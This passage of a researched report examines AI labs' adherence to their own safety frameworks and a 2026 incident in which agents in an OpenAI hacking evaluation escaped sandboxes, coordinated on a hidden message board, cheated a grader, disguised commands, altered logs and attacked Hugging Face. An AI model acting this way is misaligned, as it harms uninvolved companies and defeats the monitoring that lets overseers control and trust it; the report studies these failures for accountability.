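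| Court brief, April 2025 | Promises of nonprofit control | — | — | Keep that control |
| Adler in The New York Times, October 2025 | Handling of sexual content in 2021 | OpenAI's assurances need proof | — | Publish the evidence |
| Sharma, February 2026 | Unspecified pressures | Values often failed to guide actions | The world is in peril | — |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Colleagues' fears about AI | OpenAI and Anthropic act irresponsibly | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | — |
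| Robinson, October 2026 | A culture of rapid launches | Too little care and redundancy | Possible loss of control | Methods from aviation and nuclear power; new science |
| Irving, October 2026 | — | Other warnings are too mild | About a 50% chance that everyone dies | — |

Adler provided nearly all the detail about how OpenAI designed and ran its tests, obviously in part because of his job, but also because of the format. He spoke for two hours with an interviewer who had tested GPT-4 himself, while a post on X has little room for technical details such as solvers and misplaced brackets. The statement that made the news was his announcement three months earlier, which was mostly about the survival of humanity.

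### Culture or rules?

The former staff largely agree about the pressures on safety work. Leike, Saunders and Robinson all say that OpenAI put launches ahead of care, and Adler and Coxon describe a race that puts cautious labs at a disadvantage. They also distrust voluntary promises. The clearest example is Adler's complaint about OpenAI's commitment to test fine-tuned versions of its models. In a press report that Goldbach (2025) reposted, he said "the public deserves to know" if OpenAI isn't keeping that commitment.

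They disagree more about the remedy. Robinson wrote that people need to "look deeper than specific rules or new laws" and talk about culture. He thinks Silicon Valley's confidence that it can solve problems as they arise is dangerous. Tom's Hardware reports that he felt he should have stayed and fought for a change of thinking, but found this nearly impossible at the pace OpenAI was moving.

Adler argues that even a company full of conscientious people could lose ground to a less careful rival, so he wants binding minimum practices for all companies. He also likes a principle from his former manager, Miles Brundage, that the public should be able to verify that a lab's practices are safe even if it distrusts the people in charge.

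Robinson is right that rules have limits. A minimum testing period can give people time, but it can't make them curious about dangers nobody has listed. OpenAI left the model that attacked Hugging Face unmonitored because it had underestimated the model. A longer test might not have corrected that mistake, but a habit of planning for unexpected failures might have.

But Robinson's own difficulty in changing OpenAI from within supports Adler. If the speed of launches left no time to reform the culture, something outside the company probably has to slow the launches first. Aviation and nuclear power became safe through regulators and mandatory procedures as well as culture, and these rules help protect a careful engineer from a manager in a hurry.

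Robinson and Adler disagree less than it appears from Robinson's essay. A week after it was published, Robinson said on WBOI that government could make redundancy "an expectation", but he didn't say whether he meant a law. If he did, he and Adler differ mainly over which change should come first. Adler's is easier to write into law because an inspector can count days of testing.

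## Have the labs kept to their own standards?

Labs have broken their own safety rules several times, mostly in small ways. The public record contains eleven cases in which a lab or its partner allegedly fell short of its own standards. Four are fairly clear breaches. In most of the others, the company had worded its rule loosely enough to defend itself, or had no rule on the point. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped work on safety grounds several times, usually after something had gone wrong.

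### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

The oldest case concerns a rule that OpenAI shared with Microsoft, its largest investor at the time. Microsoft (2023) described a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes dated from 2021, in a submission for that year's AI safety summit in Britain. Models above certain capability thresholds went to the board before their "first release or downstream deployment". Microsoft gave GPT-4 as an example of a model the board had reviewed.

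But Microsoft had already tried an early version of GPT-4 on the public in India without the board's approval. In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot made the front page of The New York Times after it told a columnist that it loved him. Fortune (2023) then found the first trace of the Indian test, a complaint about the same chatbot that a user in India had posted on November 23, 2022. Microsoft said its Indian tests had used "earlier models", according to Semafor, which criticised the company for not disclosing them at the start. The phrase does not make clear whose models they were.

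In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, said in a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald that he had been told Microsoft ran the test without the board's approval. By his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. His knowledge was second-hand, and he said only that some OpenAI employees believed the model was GPT-4.

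Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied it, saying that the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models and that a predecessor of the safety board had approved the first release based on GPT-4 in early 2023. It is unclear which predecessor he meant, since Microsoft had dated the board's processes to 2021. Platformer pointed out that this was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the article and that Microsoft denied it, so the claim looked weak.

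Kokotajlo turned out to be right about the model. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarises a New Yorker investigation based on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents. It reports that Microsoft went ahead against OpenAI's advice and has since confirmed testing GPT-4 on Bing in India. Madhyamam says Microsoft confirmed this after The New Yorker's article appeared in April 2026, but the timing is less certain than the confirmation itself because Madhyamam was summarising another publication's work.

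OpenAI's board also had trouble finding out about the test. Tasha McCauley, then a director, heard about it informally after a board meeting at which Sam Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the breach was "kind of completely ignored".

Microsoft skipped the required review before release, and OpenAI took no action. The test seems to have done little damage beyond some strange conversations, but a review achieves very little if a partner can skip it without consequences.

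*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, alleges that in winter 2022 Altman told the directors that the joint board had given safety approval to three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. It adds that Helen Toner later learned the joint board had approved only one.

The second allegation comes from sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury* that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no". Murati risked prosecution if she lied, so her account is stronger evidence than an anonymous quotation. But she now runs a competing AI company, and Musk owns another.

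Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, who led OpenAI's dangerous-capability evaluations with Steven Adler, to testify in the same trial. Piedmont Exedra reports that she was one of three witnesses that day who suggested OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission. That claim is broader than Murati's, and a single email from the legal department could not settle it.

### GPT-4o: a week of tests and an incomplete scorecard

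GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, was the first big test of the company's Preparedness Framework. The 2023 version of the framework barred the release of models rated above Medium risk but set no minimum time for testing.

That July, The Washington Post reported that testers had squeezed the evaluations into one week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. The article, which the Sun Journal carried, relied on three anonymous people familiar with the matter. One complained that OpenAI had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". Fortune (2024) later reported that the testing took nine days, also citing unnamed sources.

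The Post also spoke to a member of the Preparedness team, who confirmed the main facts but said that a week was enough to finish the tests, though the timing had been "squeezed". His team had practised beforehand and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April, he had also agreed with Murati and other leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

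The fallback plan answers part of the criticism well, because it meant a bad result would not have forced the team to choose between the launch date and safety. But it could help only if the testers noticed a problem in time, and the team had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results. Someone with a day or two to read a borderline result is more likely to accept the first reassuring explanation.

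An OpenAI spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", acknowledged that the launch had been stressful and promised more time in future. The Preparedness team member recalled his colleagues saying, "Let's not do it again." In the same article, William Saunders complained of "rushed and not very solid" safety work, but he left OpenAI in February 2024, so he was probably describing earlier launches.

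A short test of the final model matters less if a lab has thoroughly tested a recent version and found it far below the threshold. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed for this by including a safety margin to cover the gaps between evaluations. OpenAI's framework made release depend on a model's score with safeguards in place, which makes it more important to test a version very close to the finished product. Rushing GPT-4o's tests was poor practice, but it is hard to call it a breach, because the framework's wording was ambiguous and most employees expected the model to pass.

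The scorecard is a clearer case. OpenAI had promised to publish a model's level in each risk category, before and after safeguards. At the launch of GPT-4o, it said only that the model did not score above Medium in any of them. Outside readers noticed that this fell short of the framework. OpenAI then added a short "Risk Scorecard" to its GPT-4o page, but it gave a single overall rating of Medium.

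OpenAI broke its promise at launch and kept it about three months later, when it published the full breakdown in the GPT-4o system card in August. Three of the four categories were rated Low, and persuasion was borderline Medium. These ratings were reassuring, but nobody outside the company could have known them in May.

OpenAI also misdescribed the framework that summer. It said publicly that it would not release a model that crossed the "medium" threshold until it had put sufficient safeguards in place. Under the framework, that requirement began at the High threshold, so the public statement made the policy sound stricter than it was.

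### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a new superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. It promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on aligning superintelligent AI over four years. In May 2024, after both leaders had resigned, Fortune cited people familiar with the team's work who said it had never received anything close to that share.

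OpenAI told US senators that summer that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, and that it was still honouring it. The original announcement gives this some support, since OpenAI said there that it expected many teams to contribute. But the stated purpose was to align superintelligence, which is much narrower than safety in general. For instance, filtering abusive requests to ChatGPT is safety work, but it wouldn't help anyone control a system smarter than its makers.

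The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because the 20% referred to computing power secured by July 2023 and would become a shrinking part of the total as OpenAI bought more chips. The four years run until 2027, so in theory the company could have given the work almost nothing at first and still kept its word. Only internal records of who used the chips, and for what, could settle the argument.

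### Days instead of months

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models. Its reporters spoke to eight people familiar with the process. One person who had worked on GPT-4 said testers had six months to examine it and found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. The same article reported the complaint about testing early checkpoints.

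OpenAI defended the shorter testing times by saying that automation had made its tests more efficient. Automation can speed up a fixed set of questions, but it helps less with the sort of discovery that took two months with GPT-4, when testers presumably didn't know in advance what they were looking for.

OpenAI had still not promised any minimum period, so short tests did not break its framework. Adler's complaint about fine-tuned versions came closer to describing a breach, because OpenAI had made an explicit promise about them. But OpenAI replaced the 2023 framework a few days after the article appeared, and from then on critics could use the old promise only to judge the company's past conduct.

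### Anthropic's list of its own lapses

In October 2024, Anthropic published an account of how well it had followed its Responsible Scaling Policy in the first year. The policy required tests for dangerous capabilities whenever the effective computing power behind a model had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. Anthropic reported that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late and had been unclear about how and where to record changes to its placeholder tests.

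Anthropic's third admission was that, in some evaluations, it might have got slightly better performance from its models with standard techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It said that the difference did not matter because its models were far enough below the thresholds, and that all the lapses posed minimal risk.

Anthropic's review, in which the company admitted to being three days late, gave outsiders information they could not have found any other way. No other lab had published a comparable list at the time. But Anthropic chose what to include, and outsiders had no way to look for anything worse. If critics treat small admissions as a scandal, companies will probably stop making them.

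A lab can also avoid a breach by changing the rule first. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third safety level to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. About a week later, it announced that it was applying this level to its new model, Claude Opus 4. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI control, pointed out the timing. Anthropic had published the change, so it broke no rule, but a reader who checked only whether the company met its standard would have missed the change.

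### Late reports from Google and xAI

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on March 25, 2025, without a safety report. In 2023, Google and other companies had promised the White House that they would publish reports on all significant new public models. Google had made further transparency commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Journalists and researchers looked for the report and could not find it.

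Google replied that the release was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available. It published a brief model card in mid-April and a fuller report later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google again said it had honoured them.

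Google opened the experimental version to free users within days, which makes its argument weaker than if only a few testers had used it. Calling a model "experimental" does not change how many people can ask it dangerous questions, and if the label is enough to postpone a report, any lab can postpone one by using it.

xAI's lapse is simpler. In February 2025, the company published a draft safety framework and said that it would release a finished version within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that monitors AI companies' promises, pointed out in May that the deadline had passed without public comment from xAI. The finished framework appeared in August. This is one of the few cases that nobody needs to interpret, because xAI had given a date.

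### GPT-5.3-Codex and California law

In February 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken California's new law on frontier AI when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on February 5, Fortune reported. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so breaking a voluntary promise could now also be illegal.

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at the High level for cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for safeguards against the model itself acting against the company's wishes, as well as against people misusing it. The Midas Project, citing OpenAI's own safety report, said the company had released the model without the safeguards against the model's own actions.

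OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber ability with the ability to work alone over long periods. It considered the framework's wording ambiguous on this point and said its tests gave no sign that GPT-5.3-Codex had the second ability. It also said it was confident it had complied with the law. OpenAI had rated the model High as a precaution, without firm evidence that it had reached the threshold.

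OpenAI's reading has a sensible basis, since a model that can't work alone for long is less likely to carry out a complicated attack on its developer. But a company that finds an ambiguity in its own rule should normally fix the text before the launch that depends on it. OpenAI gave its interpretation when it released the model, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it was an honest clarification or a convenient one. The charge remains an allegation, and only California's attorney general can take it to court under this law.

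### What stopped work in 2026

By the summer of 2026, the labs had also begun to hold back work on their most capable models. The main stoppages were these:

| Date in 2026 | Lab | What it stopped | Main trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | OpenAI | The release of GPT-6 Astra, and internal Astra work that did not meet new security controls | OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level in cyber |
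| Announced August 18 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release, for two weeks; its largest planned training run, until August 28 | The attack on Hugging Face and the finding about Astra |
| Announced August 31 | Anthropic | Cyber evaluations by outside groups; higher-risk reinforcement learning, for several weeks | Break-ins by its models during tests |
| By September 25 | OpenAI | Other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models | Agents getting around restrictions |
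| Reported September 28 | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor behaviour in internal tests |

The first stoppage is the best example of a framework working as intended. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that testers found a capability near a threshold, and that OpenAI delayed Astra's release while it strengthened its security. The company acted without waiting for Astra to hurt someone. The decision was probably easier because the finding came only weeks after the Hugging Face attack, when a launch would have been hard to defend anyway.

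In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI attributed its slower pace to the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra. It used the two-week pause to attack and strengthen its own training environments and to extend its monitoring. While the largest run waited, it continued smaller training runs and tests to gather evidence about how its models behaved. OpenAI also said it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework.

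OpenAI's published rule is not precise enough to settle whether these steps satisfied the framework. In 2025, OpenAI said that if a model reached Critical, it would halt further development until it had specified suitable safeguards. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it restarted the largest run on August 28 and placed Astra at Critical on September 1, when it also described the safeguards. OpenAI could argue that the rule did not apply until Astra had officially reached that level, and that the safeguards were ready by then. A stricter reader could argue that a company that can't rule out Critical should act as if the model has reached it, and should stop the smaller runs too.

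There is better evidence that the attack changed OpenAI's behaviour. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times story from September 2026, describes emails in which two employees warned senior executives, months before the attack, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives answered that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no new security measures followed.

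Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for raising them. He also acknowledged a "need to move faster" on security. The warning is well supported because the reporters saw the messages, though DT Next does not reproduce them in full. On this account, OpenAI did not slow the tests over this concern in the spring. It stopped a large part of its training over the same concern in the summer, but only after its models had attacked another company.

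Anthropic also paused work after an incident. At the end of July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a spokesperson then called for "stronger, shared standards" for building and securing test environments. At the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some of its training. No capability threshold seems to have required these pauses, and Anthropic had already dropped its general pledge to pause.

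Reports disagree about what caused OpenAI's pause in September. Press Trust of India traced it to September 20, when an agent in training got past a filter on the websites it could reach and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to incidents that summer in which agents had probed US government websites. In both accounts, OpenAI paused in response to something a model had already done. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

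Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. For example, an agent asked to fix one program should not start changing others. Withholding a badly behaved model from the public because of test results is close to the ideal, and OpenAI did so before the model caused any known harm.

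But the Preparedness Framework deserves only limited credit for that decision, because its thresholds concern a model's capabilities and the problem was how the model tended to behave. OpenAI had begun to demand stronger evidence of good behaviour only in August, after the Hugging Face attack. The framework was therefore the main trigger for one of the five stoppages and partly responsible for another. Incidents directly caused two more, and the stricter habits that followed them probably contributed to the fifth.

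### How the public found out

The eleven alleged lapses reached the public in three ways:

| Who brought it to light | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Current or former insiders | The India test; Altman's claim about three approvals; his claim that a model could skip the safety board; GPT-4o's short tests; computing power for superalignment; short tests in 2025 | 6 |
| Outside readers | GPT-4o's scorecard; Gemini 2.5 Pro's late report; xAI's missed deadline; GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
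| The lab itself | Anthropic's review of its first year | 1 |

Counting the India test and Altman's two statements as one case about safety approvals would change the totals to four cases each for insiders and outside readers. Outsiders can notice that a report is missing or that a launch doesn't match a promise, but only insiders are likely to know that a committee had too little time or that a partner skipped a review.

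The labs themselves announced four of the five stoppages of 2026, and the press reported the fifth. Companies have an obvious reason to publicise their caution, although in some of these announcements they also had to admit that a model had broken out of a test. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a formal process for investigating and publicly reporting unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission* (2026). The process covers the behaviour of models, so it would not cover an executive rushing a safety review.

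The sample can't show how often labs break their rules, because it leaves out breaches that nobody reported and launches where everyone followed the rules, which rarely make the news. All six insider cases involve OpenAI or its partner Microsoft, which may reflect who has left and talked as much as which company is least careful. Any such count also favors labs with vague rules, since a promise to act "appropriately" is hard to break. xAI's breach was clear largely because the company had named a deadline.

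Serious evidence can stay hidden until something else goes wrong. The two employees' emails about monitoring became public only after the attack led reporters to look into OpenAI's security. Andrew Strait, a former ethics and policy researcher at Google DeepMind, told The Washington Post in 2024 that there were "no meaningful assurances" that companies faithfully followed their internal policies. The public has detailed complaints about only a few launches and cannot tell whether the others went well or whether people who knew of problems kept quiet.

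## What did the Hugging Face incident show about internal testing?

In July 2026, one of OpenAI's dangerous-capability evaluations itself caused harm. The company was testing how well two of its models could hack, and agents running on those models broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has since published a good deal about what went wrong, so outsiders can compare employees' complaints about its testing with the company's account.

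### What the agents did

The test was ExploitGym, in which a model has to turn a given software flaw into a working attack. The model proves it has succeeded by retrieving hidden data called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet and away from each other.

The agents found that they could leave messages for one another in an internal service for downloading software, then used weaknesses in that service to reach the internet. There they collected Hugging Face users' login credentials, which were already public, and combined them with flaws in Hugging Face's systems to break in. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories and gained access to some internal data. The harm was far below OpenAI's definition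 of severe, but the victim was a real company that had no part in the test.

Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

The agents did not need the attack even to cheat. Within about four hours of setting up their main message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the grader to check how they had got the flag, so they kept looking for ways to fool it. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this.

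### The warnings and the decisions

OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Agents in training got around the controls on internet access | Around this time, an internal team noticed the access and the messages between agents |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert about unusual activity on the research network | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
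| July 5 | After the software service crashed, an alert led responders to find that agents had taken administrator control of it | Took the service offline, closed some weaknesses and rebuilt it |
| July 7 | Cyber evaluations resumed | — |
| July 8 | Agents reached the internet again and built a new message board | No reported response |
| July 11–13 | Agents attacked Hugging Face | No reported response |
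| July 16 | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| July 19 | A security tool raised an alert about activity inside OpenAI's network | Began stopping ExploitGym runs that day |
| July 20 | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in | Told Hugging Face and blocked the test; told the public on July 21 |
| August 26 | OpenAI and outside reviewers published their reports | — |

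US Representative Greg Casar gives the same dates for the first breach and the two early alerts. In a September 2 letter to Sam Altman, Casar (2026) wrote that evaluations "were allowed to continue" after both alerts. That is accurate for June 27, but after the July 5 alert, OpenAI rebuilt the service before resuming its cyber evaluations two days later. Casar's wording leaves out this attempt to fix the problem, which failed quickly. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on July 8.

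### Who noticed, and who could stop it

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The failures to act reveal more about its standards. On June 27, the responders correctly worked out that agents in a hacking test were using the software service to pass messages and move through the network, but still advised against stopping the run.

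According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for responding on July 5 did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered, although an internal team had seen the board in late May and the June responders had seen it a week before July 5. The July team treated the problem mainly as a set of security holes, and the rebuild wiped the message board only as a side effect. Someone who knew that agents kept finding ways to cooperate might have expected them to do it again.

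The late-May warning was probably the worst one to miss. OpenAI kept training the research model while agents had the unintended message board and internet access, and it later found that training had sometimes rewarded this kind of behaviour. A quick response in May could have changed both the model and the network around it.

OpenAI published two accounts on August 26 that differ slightly on how much blame it accepts. In the technical report, it said that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The accompanying blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should" instead of "could".

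OpenAI discovered that its test had caused the attack on Hugging Face only after an alert about a separate break-in. The alert concerned agents that were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems on July 19, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face had already noticed the attack and cancelled some of them, which Willison (2026) calls his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

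OpenAI's response on July 19 was also slow compared with the speed of the agents. The alert came at 12:03 universal time, and OpenAI began stopping the test runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's systems and took full control of one of the underlying machines. Stopping the tests within an hour would have prevented both.

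It is still unclear who had the authority to stop a run. OpenAI says what its on-call staff advised on June 27, but doesn't identify who made the decision or who approved the restart on July 7. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, complained that OpenAI's report contained none of the employees' reasoning. Without that reasoning, outsiders can't tell whether the people on call in June lacked authority or did not think the activity was serious.

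### Which safeguards a test needs to turn off

To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran ExploitGym without the filters that block dangerous cyber requests in its products. It also let some agents reason for far longer than those products allow. The case for thorough elicitation supports both choices, but agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message board.

OpenAI had left out other protections that had less to do with measuring ability. Its coding product instructs the model to stay within its task and uses a second model to review risky actions. In preliminary experiments after the incident, adding the product's instructions and supporting software cut the model's tendency to attack outside systems by a factor of more than 100. An instruction not to attack outside systems might slightly affect a test score, but a monitor that only observes should not.

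OpenAI had monitors that look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's chain of thought. They already covered many of its large training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but they did not run on these evaluations. In 2025, Steven Adler asked labs to close this sort of gap by monitoring all internal use of their frontier models.

OpenAI's admission also supports the two employees who warned about poor monitoring in emails that The New York Times reported in September. OpenAI had already admitted the gap in August, so its account and the emails are largely independent evidence of it.

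The documents offer less evidence that a launch deadline caused the attack. Executives had cited launch schedules in their replies to the employees, but the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype with no release date. Haste could still have affected how OpenAI set up its tests in general. Its technical report does not cover schedules, so it neither confirms nor rebuts that charge.

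OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents often described their plans openly. But OpenAI improved its monitoring with the benefit of hindsight, so the estimate may be generous. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and nobody acted effectively in June.

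### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to four patterns: cheating to get a better score, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, communication through unauthorised channels, and a tendency to adopt other agents' goals. The test encouraged the persistence. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

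Training had encouraged the cheating. In one case, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

Something like peer pressure also played a part. One agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Other agents refused to take part and described the attack as unethical in their reasoning. Models with the same training could behave differently in the same situation, so a few well-behaved test runs are weak evidence that a model is safe.

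OpenAI's technical report calls the incident an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of events. The scale was new, but much of the behaviour was not. Agents had been leaving messages and getting around internet controls since May, and one of the runs that broke into OpenAI's own systems on July 19 used a different model from the same family as Astra. Anthropic has reported similar incidents in which agents escaped a sandbox to cheat, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies.

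### The METR and Redwood review

Calls for more detail began within days of OpenAI's disclosure. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions on July 23. The company promised a technical report and said its board's Safety and Security Committee was overseeing the review. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped check the findings, but it was working for OpenAI's outside lawyers.

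OpenAI also let in three researchers: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. They spent six days on site. They had planned to spend two, from July 29 to 31, but OpenAI invited them back on August 5–6 and August 15–16 after they pointed out gaps in the data.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched in these experiments never used the board. The 91-page report appeared on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

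One agent organised much of the work and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. The researchers concluded that agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, while OpenAI put more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. The difference matters for prevention because removing published answers from the internet would do little to stop an agent that already has the answer and is trying to get it past the grader.

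In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. Casar wrote that the agents did this "to avoid detection", which is true but could mislead. In a summary of the review, Greenblatt (2026) said that the agents were mostly trying to fool an automated grader and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. The agents altered some logs, but the researchers saw no sign that they had changed the records on which the transcripts were based. Greenblatt also attributed roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol.

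OpenAI set the terms of the review:

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Payment | None, though OpenAI supplied computing credits worth about $400,000 |
| Period | June 26 to July 13; nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later |
| Questions | Seven, about how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together |
| Data | The main message board and about 1,300 transcripts; no access to the main research model |
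| Publication | OpenAI could remove any non-public information, apart from a general description of the scope and terms |
| Outside the scope | Earlier events in training, the later break-in at OpenAI, the quality of safeguards, the extent of the damage, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes |

The reviewers said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. They also admitted that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this had affected some of their judgements in drafting and editing. They stood by their substantive findings.

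Relying on AI to read the transcripts was another weakness. The three reviewers had far too much material to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to models, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Commenters on the LessWrong copy, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning*, pointed to a case in which an agent submitted harmful code with an innocent description to a private repository, and the analysing model failed to make clear that this was malicious. The reviewers caught this error, but they could not check every transcript by hand.

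The review was at least partly independent, since OpenAI gave the reviewers raw reasoning from over a thousand runs and they published findings that embarrassed it. But OpenAI controlled publication and future access, and some of those readers thought that nobody should call the review independent at all. A bigger problem is its narrow scope. The review is good evidence about what the agents did, but it did not assess how OpenAI's staff handled the warnings. For that, the public has OpenAI's own account and the leaked emails.

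### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It paused some of its training that summer and announced changes to its security, monitoring, incident response and model training. High-risk tests must now run in more isolated sandboxes, with no direct or indirect access to the live internet. OpenAI is also building tools that use its own models to attack these sandboxes and find weaknesses before an agent does.

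It plans to reward models during training for recognising a broken task and stopping, and to teach them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. This training addresses the causes of the behaviour more directly than a better sandbox does, but it may be harder to verify, since a model could behave well in the new exercises and still cheat in an unfamiliar setting.

The change most relevant to June 27 is the 30-minute pause rule, which exempts only false alarms. The June responders knew the activity was real but let the run continue. Under the new rule, the same finding would be a reason to stop if the monitor rated the alert as severe. OpenAI is also working on a system that would automatically shut down an evaluation if nobody answers.

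The decision to restart on July 7 needs a different remedy. OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who can approve a restart, but its August documents don't say who that will be or what evidence they will need. The rebuilt service had passed at least a few informal trials, in the sense that three early attempts by agents to reach outside addresses had failed, but the agents found another way in less than two days.

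### The questions from Congress

Casar had first written to OpenAI on August 10, asking for the agents' logs and answers to a list of questions. OpenAI replied on August 31, mostly by pointing him to its published reports and the METR review. In his letter two days later, Casar called the reply insufficient and set a new deadline of September 15.

Several of Casar's unanswered questions concern safety standards rather than the attack itself. He asked how often in the past year an internally deployed model had exceeded its authorised limits, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to anyone. He also asked about reports that someone had disconnected monitoring systems during earlier tests, which he said no OpenAI document had described, confirmed or denied. OpenAI has admitted failing to extend monitoring to a new kind of test, which could have been an oversight. The reported cases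 would be more serious, if true, because someone would have chosen to switch the monitoring off.

Casar also asked whether OpenAI had told law enforcement or any government agency. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement, but in July the FBI declined to tell The National (2026) whether OpenAI had contacted the bureau. Platformer pointed out that OpenAI had no obligation to publish as much detail as it did. METR says its president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony about the incident on September 30.

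Casar also asked how OpenAI had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework before the test, and whether the required safeguards were in place. The 2025 framework can apply even to a model that OpenAI never releases, but the company's technical report gives no rating for the research model. Until the company publishes one, outsiders can't tell whether the test broke OpenAI's rules or exposed a gap in them.

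## What has speaking out cost insiders?

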